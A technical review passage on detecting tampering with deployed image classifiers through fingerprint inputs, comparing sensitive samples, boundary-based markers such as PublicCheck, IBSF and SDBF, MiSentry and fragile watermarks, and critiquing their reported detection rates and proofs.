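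A finer search would help only up to a point. Ordinary image files store each pixel as one of 256 levels, so ε can't rise by less than 1/255, or about 0.004. In the example, this still leaves leads of up to 0.2, and 100 markers would miss the change about 8% of the time. A tester who holds the original model could do better by making thousands of candidates, reading the original's scores for each and keeping the 100 with the smallest leads. Le Merrer and Trédan's 100 markers failed at 0.004, but a different set might have detected the change.

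A provider trying to cut costs would gain little from such light flooring. In the imagined neuron, a threshold of 0.003 sets fewer than 4% of the weights to zero, which saves hardly any storage. The result is more worrying for changes made for other reasons, because a small change to the weights can target a few particular inputs.

### How far digits can take the argument

MNIST makes ordinary images look worse as test inputs than they often are. The digits are clean, there are only ten classes, and a good network gets nearly all of them right, so few of them lie near a boundary. Harder picture collections have more images near one. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) measured the same quantity on 270 modified networks trained on traffic signs and on photographs in 100 or 1,000 classes. Modification changed the labels of 7.09% of ordinary images on average, ranging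 from 0.24% to 21.09% depending on its type. The highest figure was for quantization, which was tested down to 4 bits per weight. Five other ways of making markers, including the one He and colleagues devised, averaged between 13% and 49% on the same networks. Markers still have an advantage there, but ordinary images are a much stronger baseline than they were on digits.

The order of the four methods is even less likely to carry over, because three small networks and one dataset of digits can't establish a ranking. The ten repetitions reduce the luck involved in drawing markers, but they can't show what would happen with other architectures or pictures. Le Merrer and Trédan did go on to test five large face-recognition models.

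Later researchers mostly built on the idea of placing markers at the boundary. In their 2025 paper on *SDBF*, Bai and colleagues describe boundary-based markers as clearly better at detection than markers chosen by how strongly the output responds to the weights. This supports the idea behind BADV, though not necessarily BADV itself. In 2024, Bai and colleagues compared their own boundary method with *PublicCheck* and the method of He and colleagues, but not with any of the four methods from the digit study, so their results don't show how BADV or WGHT would do against the newer methods.

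The digit results support a way for an owner to choose a method without knowing which is best in general. Before handing the model over, the owner can quantize, prune and fine-tune copies of it, make 100 markers in each of the four ways, and count how many labels change on each copy. This all runs on the owner's computer and requires no queries to the provider. It would have led the owner to choose WGHT for detecting fine-tuning on the MLP and BADV for detecting pruning on the IRNN. An owner worried about several modifications can mix markers from different methods in one set, since a single changed label is enough to reveal tampering.

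## Markers chosen for their reaction to changed weights

In *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks*, He, Zhang and Lee (2019) choose markers for which the network's output depends strongly on its weights. BADV does not account for this dependence, and WGHT tests it for only one random change to the weights. They call these markers sensitive samples, and had described the method a year earlier in *VerIDeep*.

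### The search for a sensitive image

Write the network's output as f(W, x), where x is the image and W the weights under consideration. The output has one component, fᵢ, for each class. If somebody changes the weights by a small amount ΔW, that component shifts by roughly

fᵢ(W + ΔW, x) − fᵢ(W, x) ≈ gᵢ · ΔW

where gᵢ = ∂fᵢ/∂W is a gradient taken with respect to the weights instead of the pixels. The tester doesn't know ΔW. He and colleagues therefore leave it out and define the sensitivity of an image as the squared size of the gradient, added up over the classes:

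G(x) = Σᵢ ‖∂fᵢ/∂W‖²

This is a good substitute if the weights change at random. When each weight shifts independently, with mean zero and variance σ², the expected squared shift in fᵢ is σ²‖gᵢ‖² in this approximation. But an attacker's changes aren't random, and a change at right angles to the gradient barely moves the output, however large the gradient is.

The search starts from a real image and computes how G responds to each pixel. It then changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises G, resets any value outside 0 to 255 to the nearest limit, and repeats. It stops after 1,000 steps, or earlier if the image has drifted too far from the real one. Each marker took 3.2 seconds on one graphics card.

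A classifier with a single neuron shows what the search looks for. Suppose it recognises stop signs from one number x, the amount of red in the picture, between 0 and 5. It computes z = wx − 4 with w = 2, converts z into a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and answers "stop sign" if p is above one half, which happens when x is above 2. The gradient of p with respect to the weight is

∂p/∂w = p(1 − p)x

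The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the classifier is most uncertain, and x is the input that the weight multiplies. The table shows four inputs before and after somebody lowers w to 1.9.

| x | p at w = 2 | Gradient | p at w = 1.9 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.119 | 0.105 | 0.109 | same |
| 2.05 | 0.525 | 0.511 | 0.474 | changes |
| 2.23 | 0.613 | 0.529 | 0.559 | same |
| 4.00 | 0.982 | 0.071 | 0.973 | same |

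The search would settle at 2.23, where the gradient is largest. A tester who reads probabilities would notice the drop from 0.613 to 0.559, but one who reads only labels would see no change. The label does change at 2.05, where the gradient is slightly smaller. The gradient's factor p(1 − p) is largest at the boundary, but its factor x grows with the input, so maximising the gradient can put a marker too far from the boundary for its label to change.

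He and colleagues include only the last layer's weights in W because, they argue, every existing attack must modify that layer. The gradient then has the same two factors as in the example, with the activity of the last hidden layer in place of x. Their single-layer classifier for the AT&T face collection shows the effect of the second factor. Its weights multiply the pixels directly, and the search made the faces brighter, with many pixels at the maximum of 255.

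Tampering can also leave the last layer unchanged. CGCL-codes' *BIV Benchmark*, a public set of scripts for testing tamper detection, includes an option that freezes the last layers. A marker near the boundary may still catch changes to earlier layers, because they alter the last layer's inputs, but the search doesn't select markers for this.

### Weights that a marker cannot reach

Suppose two neurons feed the last layer. Marker A activates them at 3 and 0, and marker B at 1 and 1. If the raw score is the sum of each activation times its weight, its gradient with respect to the weights is the pair of activations, so A has a sensitivity of 9 and B has 2. If somebody raises the second neuron's weight by 0.1, B's score rises by 0.1. A's score doesn't change, and wouldn't even if the weight rose by 100, because A activates that neuron at 0.

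Ranking markers by sensitivity would therefore always favour A and never test the second weight. He and colleagues generate a large pool of markers and select those that activate the most new neurons. Their method would pick B first, because B activates both neurons.

Finding the set of markers that activates the most neurons is a maximum coverage problem, and no known method solves it quickly for every large pool. But a greedy method, which repeatedly adds the marker that activates the most new neurons, always covers at least 63% as many neurons as the best set of the same size. In an example from VGG-Face, ten markers chosen greedily activated 3,296 of 4,096 neurons, or 80.5%. An attacker who changed only the weights leading out of the other 800 neurons would not change any of the ten answers.

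Coverage also counts a neuron as soon as one marker activates it, however weakly. The marker's output then depends on that neuron's weights, but the top label's score may still be too far ahead of the others for a change in those weights to alter the label.

### Labels, rankings and probabilities

In 2018, He and colleagues tested the method on a trojaned VGG-Face model, a traffic-sign classifier poisoned in two ways, and a CIFAR-10 classifier reduced to 8-bit weights. One poisoning makes the sign classifier give stop signs any wrong label, and the other usually makes it label them as 100 km/h speed limits. The table shows how often a single marker chosen by coverage revealed each change, depending on what the service returned.

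| Tampering | Top-1 label | Top three labels | Top probability, two decimals | All probabilities, two decimals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan | 94.1% | 100% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Stop sign to any wrong sign | 87.7% | 100% | 88.8% | 88.8% |
| Stop sign to speed limit | 97.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 8-bit weights | 50.3% | 100% | 49.8% | 71.2% |

The top three labels, in order, reveal more changes than the top label alone because their order depends on more comparisons between classes. A small change to the weights can leave the first class well ahead but swap the second and third. Rounding the probabilities to two decimals hides such a swap when both round to 0.00, as He and colleagues saw with the traffic signs.

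For the 8-bit model, two markers detected the change 84.7% of the time from labels, but only 69.9% of the time from the top probability. He et al. say the model returns this probability in addition to the label, and extra information can't make detection worse. The figures make sense only if the test compared the rounded probabilities and ignored the labels.

### What the 99.95% rests on

In 2019, He and colleagues claimed a detection rate above 99.95% on all the attacks they evaluated. The rate holds for top-1 labels, the hardest of these settings, but the number of markers needed to reach it varies. Three were enough for the trojan and both poisoned sign classifiers. Detecting the compressed model, which they had retrained to recover its accuracy, took eight markers to reach 99.96%.

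The paper's figures for compression are inconsistent. In one table, eight markers gave a miss rate below 0.1%, but a second table lists 18 as the number needed for a 0.1% miss rate. In the 2018 version, detecting compression 99.96% of the time took ten markers. An owner worried about compression should plan for more than eight.

The rate also measures something narrower than it seems to. He and colleagues repeated each experiment 10,000 times with new selections of markers, but don't say how many tampered models they made for each attack. If there was one trojaned VGG-Face, 99.95% describes how reliably a set of markers catches that trojan. Selecting new markers and testing them on the same model doesn't show how many other trojans they would catch.

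Their other headline result is that markers need up to 103 times fewer queries than ordinary images. This figure comes from the speed-limit attack, where reaching a target of one miss in 100 million took three markers or 309 ordinary images. They ran 100 million repetitions to measure it, so a rate that low amounts to about one observed miss. At the more usual target of 99% detection, the saving is smaller.

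| Tampering | Ordinary images for 99% | Markers for 99% | Ordinary images for one miss in 100 million | Markers for one miss in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan | 21 | 2 | 74 | 4 |
| Stop sign to any wrong sign | 83 | 2 | 332 | 4 |
| Stop sign to speed limit | 77 | 2 | 309 | 3 |
| 8-bit weights | 126 | 8 | 502 | 31 |

Detecting the trojan takes 19 fewer queries with markers than with ordinary photographs. If 21 ordinary photographs reveal the tampering 99% of the time, the trojan must have changed the labels of about one in five, so it was not stealthy. Markers would be more useful against a trojan that didn't change the labels of ordinary photographs, but the experiment doesn't include one.

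Sensitive samples expose tampering more often than ordinary photographs partly because they are unusual images. On VGG-Face, He and colleagues also tried adding random noise to photographs, rotating them and distorting them. All three kinds of altered photograph exposed the trojan more often than untouched ones did, but less often than sensitive samples.

They also tested random damage by adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to a share of the weights in the AT&T classifier. They detected over 95% of cases when 1% of the weights were changed. This setting is easy because a single-layer network has no hidden neurons that could be inactive, and noise of that size is large compared with the weights of most trained classifiers.

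The 2019 paper adds an attacker who knows the method. This attacker generates sensitive samples from the original model and fine-tunes the tampered model on them to try to make the owner's markers useless. The fine-tuning instead made the tampering easier to detect. The chance that one marker missed the first kind of stop-sign attack fell from 12.3% to 4.8%, and for the speed-limit attack it fell from 2.2% to 0.02%. He and colleagues explain that the extra training moved the model further from the original, and other markers detected the change. This result applies only to the method they tested. An attacker who kept the weights close to the original while matching its answers on thousands of sensitive samples might do better, but the experiment did not include such an attack.

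### Solvers and wider searches

Two groups replaced the small-step search, which ends at a peak of G that depends on the starting image and may not be the highest.

*Sensitive Samples Revisited* (Docena, Wahl and colleagues, 2021) uses a constraint solver, Z3, to find a good enough marker rather than the most sensitive one. A constraint solver looks for values that satisfy a set of equations and inequalities, or proves that none exist. Here the conditions describe the network and require the marker to be a modified real picture of a speed-limit sign that the original network still classifies as a speed limit. They also describe a typical trojan, which raises 30% of the last layer's weights by 0.05 to 0.25 and leaves the rest unchanged or lower. Under that change, the marker's raw score for "stop" must rise by at least 1.

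For the picture they started from, raising the score by 1, from −4.85 to −3.85, raises the probability of "stop" from 0.8% to 2.1%. Their test can detect this change because they assume the service returns probabilities, and they raise the alarm at a shift of one percentage point. They tolerate smaller shifts because different machines round differently. The marker they found shifted the probability by 7.4 percentage points on an actual trojaned network, whereas storing the weights in 16 bits instead of 32 shifted it by less than a thousandth of a point.

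A shift of 7.4 points usually does not change the label. In a later round on five networks, the shifts ranged from 2.5 to 98.6 points. With two classes, any shift above 50 points must move the probability across one half. The label therefore changed on the two networks with shifts of 83.4 and 98.6 points, but it may not have changed on the other three.

The equations are hard to solve because each hidden neuron either passes on its sum or outputs zero, and the equations differ between the two cases. Docena and colleagues' smallest network has 60 hidden neurons, which gives 2⁶⁰ combinations, about 10¹⁸. They therefore count how often each neuron is on for the training pictures, fix every neuron in its usual state and try to solve the simpler problem. If that fails, they free the neuron with the least regular behaviour and try again. This method found markers for networks with up to 120 hidden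 neurons, each within five minutes when they allowed 20 seconds per attempt. At 180 hidden neurons, the solver ran out of resources. All these networks read grey pictures of only 14 by 14 pixels, so the approach is far from handling a network as large as VGG-Face.

Kuttichira, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Detection of Compromised Models Using Bayesian Optimization*, also look for the inputs with the highest sensitivity, but search more widely. Bayesian optimisation tries a few inputs, fits a statistical model to the results, and uses it to choose the next input, either where the model predicts a high value or where it is still uncertain. This works poorly with thousands of pixels, so they first train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from the list, and then search among these lists. They returned to the problem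 in *Verification of integrity of deployed deep learning models using Bayesian Optimization* (2022).

*Neural-BO* (2023), which uses a neural network as the statistical model, includes the same task as one of its applications. It reports nearly 90% detection from top-1 labels with at least eight markers. He and colleagues passed 99% with five or fewer markers on each of their four main attacks, but they tested their own networks, so the two figures don't show which search is better. The tester still needs the weights for the Bayesian search, because *Neural-BO* maximises the gradient of the output with respect to them.

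### Training markers on tampered copies

All these searches measure sensitivity on scores or probabilities and without knowing the real ΔW. MiSentry, a method from 2024, tackles the second problem by using actual tampered models. Chaoxiang He, Xiaofan Bai and colleagues introduced it in *Towards Stricter Black-box Integrity Verification of Deep Neural Network Models*; this He is not the author of *VerIDeep*. The owner makes a collection of modified copies of the original, with weights W₁ to Wₙ, and adjusts the pixels of an image so that the copies' outputs move as far as possible from the original's. In simplified form, the search maximises

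(1/n) Σₖ D(f(W, x) ‖ f(Wₖ, x))

This is the expected sensitivity of Bai and colleagues, with the same measure D of how much two lists of probabilities differ, but averaged over n real tamperings instead of all possible ones. Like WGHT, MiSentry tampers with copies of the network in advance, but it also alters the images. Unlike the gradient formula, it doesn't depend on the weight changes being small. However, the owner has to make the tampered copies and run all those in use at each step of the search.

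In the supplement to their 2025 paper, Bai and colleagues tabulate the detection rates of MiSentry and sensitive samples on ImageNet with a single marker. The table covers six of the nine kinds of tampering they tested.

| Tampering | Sensitive samples | MiSentry |
|---|---|---|
| Light fine-tuning of the last layer | 35.4% | 84.9% |
| Unlearning (removing the effect of some training data) | 43.1% | 86.6% |
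| Trojan | 67.1% | 89.8% |
| Pruning | 72.2% | 91.3% |
| Quantization | 81.2% | 92.5% |
| Flipped bits | 91.2% | 92.3% |

Sensitive samples did worst at detecting light fine-tuning of the last layer, which He and colleagues designed them to monitor. A large gradient evidently helps little when the weights change only slightly and the predicted label still outscores the next one by some margin. MiSentry gains most in these cases.

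It is harder to say whether a marker chosen this way would do as well against tampering outside the collection. If a marker's top class leads by 0.1 and every tampered copy in the collection lowers that lead by 0.5, the marker catches all of them. Unrelated tampering of the same strength is as likely to raise the lead by 0.5 as to lower it, so the marker catches it about half the time. An ordinary image with a lead of 5 wouldn't catch it at all. The small lead therefore helps against unknown tampering, but choosing a marker for its reaction to particular changes helps only as far as the new change resembles them.

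MiSentry's rates of 85% to 94% are well above one half, probably because the nine kinds of tampering push its markers in similar directions, the markers have more than two classes nearly tied, or the collection included most of the kinds in the test. The table doesn't separate the kinds MiSentry trained on from new ones, so the explanation remains uncertain.

An owner can test how well markers for one model detect unfamiliar kinds of tampering by leaving out one kind at a time during training. CGCL-codes provides scripts for fine-tuning, pruning, quantization, several poisoning attacks, unlearning and other changes. For example, the owner trains markers on a collection with no pruned copies, then measures their detection rate on pruned copies. The owner repeats this for each other kind and plans with the lowest rate. That rate may still be too optimistic, since a new attack can differ more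 from the listed kinds than they differ from each other.

### Training the model to break

In fragile watermarking, the owner retrains the model to create inputs on which it is sensitive, instead of searching for existing ones. In *Fragile Neural Network Watermarking with Trigger Image Set* (2021), Zhu and colleagues generate a set of images from a secret key, give each a label, and train the model alternately on ordinary pictures and the secret images until it classifies both as intended. These "trigger images" are test inputs, unrelated to a trojan's trigger. If somebody later fine-tunes the model on other data, nothing in that training preserves the labels of the secret images, and some of them change.

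The procedure is nearly the same as for an ownership watermark, except that the model should only just learn the secret images, so that small changes to its weights break the mark. *A Survey of Fragile Model Watermarking* (2024) traces the idea of checking a model's integrity this way to 2019 work by He and colleagues, although their method leaves the model unchanged.

Some owners want a mark that breaks only when someone tampers with the model maliciously. *Semi-Fragile Neural Network Watermarking Based on Adversarial Examples* (2024) reports up to 100% detection of malicious tampering, while tolerating fine-tuning, pruning and quantization with an accuracy above 75%. This suits an owner who regularly compresses the model, but not one who suspects the provider of compressing it to save money, because the mark is designed to tolerate compression.

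A fragile watermark requires the owner to change the model, which the other methods in this section do not. Retraining can reduce accuracy, as it did for the ownership watermark with 20 pictures on ImageNet. Even if accuracy stays the same, some ordinary pictures may get new labels, so the owner has to repeat any checks made before the retraining and approve the watermarked version as the new original. A model already running on thousands of devices can't gain a watermark without an update to all of them. To avoid these problems, Lin and Wu (2022), in *Verifying Integrity of Deep Ensemble Models by Lossless Black-box Watermarking*, use sensitive samples to protect an ensemble, a group of models that answer together. They call the method a watermark, but it is lossless, meaning it doesn't change the models' answers.

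## Markers placed where several classes meet

The search for sensitive samples doesn't take into account the gap between the top class's score and the others. BADV closes this gap, but only between the top class and one other, and it needs access to the weights. Later methods either work without the weights or use inputs on which more than two classes tie.

### Changing a picture until its label flips

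*PublicCheck*, by Shuo Wang and colleagues, uses only the original model's answers to make markers on the border between two classes. It is meant partly for brokers who sell access to other companies' models. A broker may receive a model as an encrypted program, which it can query but not read.

The method alters pictures through an autoencoder, the kind of network that Kuttichira and colleagues used to narrow their search. The tester looks for the smallest change to z, a picture's compressed list of numbers, that makes the original model label the rebuilt picture differently. The tester then draws many random changes from a bell curve centred on this smallest change, with spread σ, and rebuilds a picture from each. A filter removes pictures that look too different from reference pictures of the class, and the tester keeps one of the rest at random.

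Suppose one number in the list controls the slant of a handwritten 7, and the model classifies the digit as a 1 once that number rises by 0.40. With σ = 0.05, two draws might give rises of 0.37 and 0.44. The model still classifies the first picture as a 7 but classifies the second as a 1. The two markers lie on opposite sides of the boundary, so together they can reveal a shift in either direction.

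To find the point where the label flips, Wang and colleagues minimise the lead of the original label y over its nearest rival:

max(0, log f_y(x′) − max log f_c(x′))

Here x′ is the rebuilt picture, f_c(x′) is the probability of class c, and the second maximum runs over all classes except y. Without the weights, they can't calculate how this lead responds to z, so they try random changes to z and move in the directions that shrink the lead, generally for fewer than 100 rounds. This search needs the original's probabilities, not just its labels. A tester with only labels could increase the change in steps until the label flips, then repeatedly halve the last step to locate the flip more precisely.

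In 2024, Bai and colleagues questioned whether making markers without the weights has any practical advantage. The owner has the weights, and can make the markers and give them to a trusted third party, who passes them on to anyone who wants to run the test. They also warned that if somebody tampered with the model before the broker received it, the broker would record the tampered model's answers as correct, and the test would never detect that tampering. Both points are convincing for an owner who holds the original, but a broker without the weights can still use the method to detect later changes.

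Wang and colleagues tested pruning and three kinds of trojan on digits, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and photographs of faces. Five markers detected the tampering every time. Ordinary pictures chosen at random detected the trojans only about 10% to 20% of the time. The table shows how the result depends on σ, which determines how close the markers lie to the boundary. The column for independent markers gives 1 − (1 − p)², where p is the rate for a single marker.

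| Spread σ | One marker | Two markers | Two independent markers | Five markers | Seconds to make a CIFAR-10 marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 65.1% | 95.7% | 87.8% | 100% | 7.8 |
| 0.05 | 59.0% | 94.9% | 83.2% | 100% | 2.1 |
| 0.10 | 44.5% | 87.9% | 69.2% | 95.5% | 1.3 |
| 0.50 | 30.3% | 53.4% | 51.4% | 84.3% | 0.6 |

At the widest spread, two markers do about as well as two independent ones would. At the smaller spreads they do much better, which fits the idea that markers just inside a boundary detect changes that those just outside it miss, and vice versa. The rates are averages over 1,000 repetitions of making and selecting markers, so, like the 99.95% for sensitive samples, they are weak evidence about attacks outside the test.

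Wang and colleagues found that two of their markers detected pruning of the CIFAR-10 classifier 98% of the time, and two sensitive samples did so about 84% of the time. Their explanation is that pruning removes the weights that contribute least to the output, while sensitive samples are built to react to the weights that contribute most.

### Bringing more classes level

Near a border between two classes, a marker tests only the balance between those two. In *AID* (2021), Aramoon, Chen and Qu look for inputs on which all the classes score about the same, which they call edge-points. They report that at most four edge-points, read through top-1 labels, detect eight kinds of tampering, including backdoors, poisoned training data and compression. According to Bai and colleagues, the search minimises the variance of the logits:

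V(x) = (1/C) Σᵢ (zᵢ − z̄)²

where zᵢ is the logit of class i, z̄ is the average logit and C is the number of classes. V is zero only when every class has the same score. For three classes with logits of 5, 5 and 2, it equals 2, so the search continues even though the top two classes already tie.

Bai and colleagues let the tester choose how many classes should tie. Their method is called IBSF, for intersecting-boundary-sensitive fingerprinting. It starts from an ordinary picture, takes the K classes to which the original model gives the highest probabilities, and maximises their partial entropy:

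H(x) = −Σ yᵢ log yᵢ

The sum runs over the K chosen classes, and yᵢ is the probability of class i. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability. Suppose K = 3 and the model gives the starting picture probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. The entropy is then 0.38. It would be 0.69 if two classes shared all the probability equally, and would reach its maximum of log 3, or 1.10, if all three did. Maximising the entropy therefore moves the picture towards the place where the three classes meet.

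For K = 2, the maximum gives each of the two chosen classes a probability of about 0.37, because −y log y is largest at y = 1/e. That leaves 0.26 for the other classes, whereas Bai and colleagues say that the two chosen classes end up with nearly all the probability. The difference doesn't affect a label test, because the two classes still tie for first place. With three or more chosen classes the discrepancy disappears, because three shares of 0.37 would add up to more than one.

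The search changes the picture in small steps:

xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + η ∇H(xₖ))

In this formula, k counts the steps, η sets the step size, and ∇H is the gradient of the entropy with respect to the pixels, which again requires the weights. Clip keeps the total change to the picture within a fixed maximum ε, so the marker still looks like the original photograph. When the search ends, the tester records whichever of the nearly tied classes comes first.

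Bai and colleagues printed markers from several methods next to their source pictures. The IBSF markers show almost no visible change. *PublicCheck* changes the content of a picture instead of its individual pixels, and in the printed example it distorted the area around a wolf's eye.

### The hardest tamperings on small pictures

Bai and colleagues tested IBSF on CIFAR-10 with a 20-layer network and on GTSRB, a collection of traffic-sign photographs, with a seven-layer network. Two of their six kinds of tampering changed the model as little as possible. In the targeted attack, they picked one training picture, gave it the wrong label that was easiest to reach, and fine-tuned only the last layer. In the degradation attack, they mislabeled one training picture at random and fine-tuned the whole network.

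On CIFAR-10, a single marker detected the targeted attack 35.7% of the time with K = 2 and 65.2% of the time with K = 10. The K = 10 rate is 132% higher than *PublicCheck*'s in the same test, which implies a rate of about 28% for *PublicCheck*. On GTSRB, the K = 10 rate was 89% higher than *PublicCheck*'s. Wang and colleagues did not test tampering this slight.

Sensitive samples did slightly better than IBSF in one case. With K = 2 and a single marker, IBSF's detection rate for the Trojan attack was 3.7% lower on CIFAR-10 and 2.1% lower on GTSRB. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the attack heavily changing the last layer, which sensitive samples monitor. With K = 10, IBSF's detection rate was higher by up to 16.7% and 18.5%, respectively.

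The paper reports perfect detection with five markers for all six kinds of tampering on both datasets once K exceeds 8, which on CIFAR-10 means K = 10. For the targeted attack, the rate can't be exactly 100%, and the reported figure is probably rounded. The five markers were drawn at random from a pool of 1,000, so the formula with the average triggering ratio gives an upper limit on the expected detection rate. That limit is 1 − (1 − 0.652)⁵, or about 99.5%, and roughly five of the 1,000 trials should have missed the attack.

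### What the proof establishes

Bai and colleagues also give a proof that sensitivity increases with K. Let y be the list of probabilities that the original gives to a marker, and y + Δy the list after tampering. They measure the difference between the two by their cross-entropy:

D(y ‖ y + Δy) = −Σᵢ (yᵢ + Δyᵢ) log yᵢ

They assume that tampering is equally likely to move the nearby boundary in any direction, so that each Δyᵢ averages zero. Averaging over all tamperings then leaves

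S(x) = −Σᵢ yᵢ log yᵢ

If K classes tie at 1/K and the others have no probability, S(x) equals log K. This increases with K, which completes the proof.

The algebra is correct, but S(x) no longer contains Δy. It is the entropy of the original model's output, so it has the same value whether the tampering is severe, slight or absent. Even if nobody touches the model, a marker where two classes tie has a "sensitivity" of 0.69, and one where ten classes tie has 2.30. The proof shows that the original model is more uncertain when more classes tie, but not that tampering is more likely to change the label.

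The problem comes from cross-entropy, which isn't zero when the two lists are identical. In a poster for the same work, Bai and colleagues define sensitivity by the *change* in cross-entropy that tampering causes. Subtracting the value before tampering leaves −Σ Δyᵢ log yᵢ. Under their assumption, this averages to zero for every input, so it can't be used to rank markers.

A better measure is relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the lists are identical. Suppose tampering adds an independent random shift, with mean zero and variance s², to each of K tied logits. If the shifts are small, the relative entropy is about half the variance of the shifts among the K classes. On average this comes to

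(s²/2)(1 − 1/K)

Unlike log K, this quantity depends on how strong the tampering is. It still increases with K, from 0.25s² for two classes to 0.45s² for ten, so the proof's conclusion holds under this assumption. But while log K grows without limit, this quantity never exceeds 0.5s², so most of the benefit comes from the first few classes.

A year later, on the conference page for their next method, Bai and colleagues wrote that existing boundary methods "remain conceptual" and don't explain why inputs near the boundary are more sensitive. That criticism also applies to their own earlier proof. The abstract in the published proceedings omits that sentence.

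### One chance in K

A simpler argument deals with the label directly. Suppose K classes tie exactly, and tampering shifts their scores by random amounts that favour no class over another. Statisticians call such shifts exchangeable, meaning that swapping the shifts of any two classes leaves the probabilities the same. Each class is then equally likely to end up with the highest score. The recorded label survives with probability 1/K and changes with probability

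1 − 1/K

The shifts don't have to be independent of each other. Their size doesn't matter either, because any difference between them breaks an exact tie.

By this argument, a marker where two classes tie detects half of all tamperings, one where four tie detects 75%, and one where ten tie detects 90%. If the markers miss independently, 99% detection takes seven markers when two classes tie, four when four tie, and two when ten tie. Increasing the number of tied classes from ten to a hundred would save only one more query.

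The measured rates for the targeted attack on CIFAR-10 are lower than predicted, at 35.7% instead of 50% and 65.2% instead of 90%. Both are between 71% and 73% of the predicted rate. This would fit if about seven in ten markers were so close to a tie that the attack could tip them either way, and at the rest one class led by too much for the attack to overturn. Two measurements are too few to confirm this, but one class must still lead at some markers, because a search in small steps rarely ends on an exact tie.

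The targeted attack also affects some classes more than others, because fine-tuning on one mislabelled picture mainly raises the score of the wrong class and lowers that of the right one. Of the 45 possible pairs of ten classes, 28 contain neither of these two. A marker between such a pair would hardly react, even if its tie were exact. A marker where all ten classes tie always includes both. A large K therefore has an advantage against tampering aimed at particular classes that is not included in the 1/K argument.

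Measured rates can also be higher than the argument predicts. The markers in *PublicCheck* lie between two classes, which predicts a detection rate of 50%, but a single marker detected trojans in CIFAR-10 classifiers 76% of the time. The shifts can't have been exchangeable in that case. The trojans must have moved the scores mostly in the direction that changes the recorded labels, or brought a third class to the top. An owner shouldn't use 1 − 1/K to plan the number of queries, but it explains why a marker with more tied classes should generally do better.

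### Providers who collect markers

A provider who has collected old markers can retrain a tampered model to give the expected answers to them. When He and colleagues tried this with sensitive samples, the tampering became easier to detect. Wang and colleagues got the opposite result with a larger collection. They trained a compressed model on 1,000 sensitive samples for each class, together with clean pictures, and it then gave the expected label on more than 80% of new sensitive samples. The same attack on their own markers succeeded on less than 2% of them.

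Bai and colleagues tried a similar attack on IBSF. They made 1,000 markers for the attacker and retrained backdoored and degraded CIFAR-10 models until none of these markers detected the tampering. The detection rate for a separate set of 1,000 markers fell by only about 10%. Their explanation is that each marker starts from a different picture and ends up near a different part of the boundary, so fixing the answers in one place has little effect elsewhere.

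They ran this attack for K = 2 and K = 6, but not for K = 10, where IBSF detects the most. On CIFAR-10, the tester can choose among 45 pairs of classes or 210 groups of six, but there is only one group of ten. Bai and colleagues note that a smaller K gives the tester more boundaries to choose from. An attacker might therefore learn more easily how the original model answers near the point where all ten classes meet. An owner can reduce that risk by mixing markers with different values of K.

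A dishonest provider would gain more from recognising markers than from learning them, because it could then answer the markers with a stored copy of the original model and everything else with the cheaper one. Wang and colleagues built a detector that rebuilds each incoming picture with an autoencoder and measures the error. It flagged more than 91% of 1,000 markers made by altering pixels, but less than 2.3% of Wang and colleagues' own markers, which had already been produced by an autoencoder.

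IBSF also alters pixels. Its markers look natural to people, but such a detector might still catch them, and Wang and colleagues didn't include them in their test. An owner who suspects the provider of screening queries should run such a detector on the markers before using them. *PublicCheck* may be the safer choice in that case, even though its markers detect slight tampering less often.

### Ties between large scores

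Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so IBSF rates a tie at a logit of 2 exactly as highly as a tie at 8. The weights may affect the two ties very differently.

Suppose a model measures two features of a picture, a and b, and gives one class the score 2a and another the score 2b. A marker with a = 1.1 and b = 1 has scores of 2.2 and 2, and a marker with a = 4.1 and b = 4 has scores of 8.2 and 8. In both cases the first class leads by 0.2 and has a probability of 55%. If someone lowers the first class's weight from 2 to 1.9, the first marker's scores become 2.09 and 2, so its label stays the same, but the second marker's scores become 7.79 and 8, so its label changes.

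SDBF, or steep-decision-boundary fingerprinting, looks for markers of the second kind. Bai and colleagues introduced it in 2025 to combine the two main approaches, nearness to the boundary and a strong reaction to the weights. The search makes the top K logits nearly equal while keeping them large. A simple objective with this effect is

‖z‖ − λ·σ(z)

where z is the list of the top K logits, ‖z‖ is its overall size, σ(z) is the spread of its values, and λ sets how much the spread counts. Maximising the size alone could produce a picture that the model classifies with great confidence. Minimising the spread alone would accept a tie at any height, as IBSF does.

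SDBF uses large logits as a proxy for the sensitivity that He and colleagues calculate. Their measure is a derivative with respect to the weights, so optimizing an image for it requires a second differentiation, with respect to the pixels. Optimizing for large logits requires only one, so SDBF's search takes less computation.

The substitution works when large scores come from strongly active neurons, because every change to a weight is then multiplied by a large number. It helps only if tampering affects the tied classes differently. In the example, lowering both weights to 1.9 would turn the scores of 8.2 and 8 into 7.79 and 7.6 without changing the label. A steep boundary can also make an exact tie harder to reach, because rounding each pixel to one of 256 levels leaves a larger lead where scores change quickly with the pixels.

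If every search headed for the steepest part of the boundary, many markers could end up in the same region and miss the same tampering. Bai and colleagues therefore add a Max Boundary Coverage Strategy, which spreads the markers over different parts of the boundary. To the same end, He and colleagues selected markers by the neurons they activate. For top-1 labels, covering the boundary is more direct, since a label changes only when the boundary crosses the marker.

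Bai and colleagues report that SDBF is faster and more sensitive than the earlier label-only methods. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, five IBSF markers with a large K detect nearly all the tampering in their tests, so a better method can improve on them mainly by using fewer queries or detecting smaller changes.

SDBF relies on steep boundaries, so it was also tested on models trained to avoid them. Adversarial training teaches a network to classify pictures correctly even after they have been altered to fool it, which tends to make its scores change more gradually from one picture to the next. The test used two large adversarially trained networks for CIFAR-10, which classify 92.4% and 93.3% of normal test pictures correctly and 67.3% and 70.7% of altered ones. The tampering was a very light fine-tuning of the last layer, and each test used one marker.

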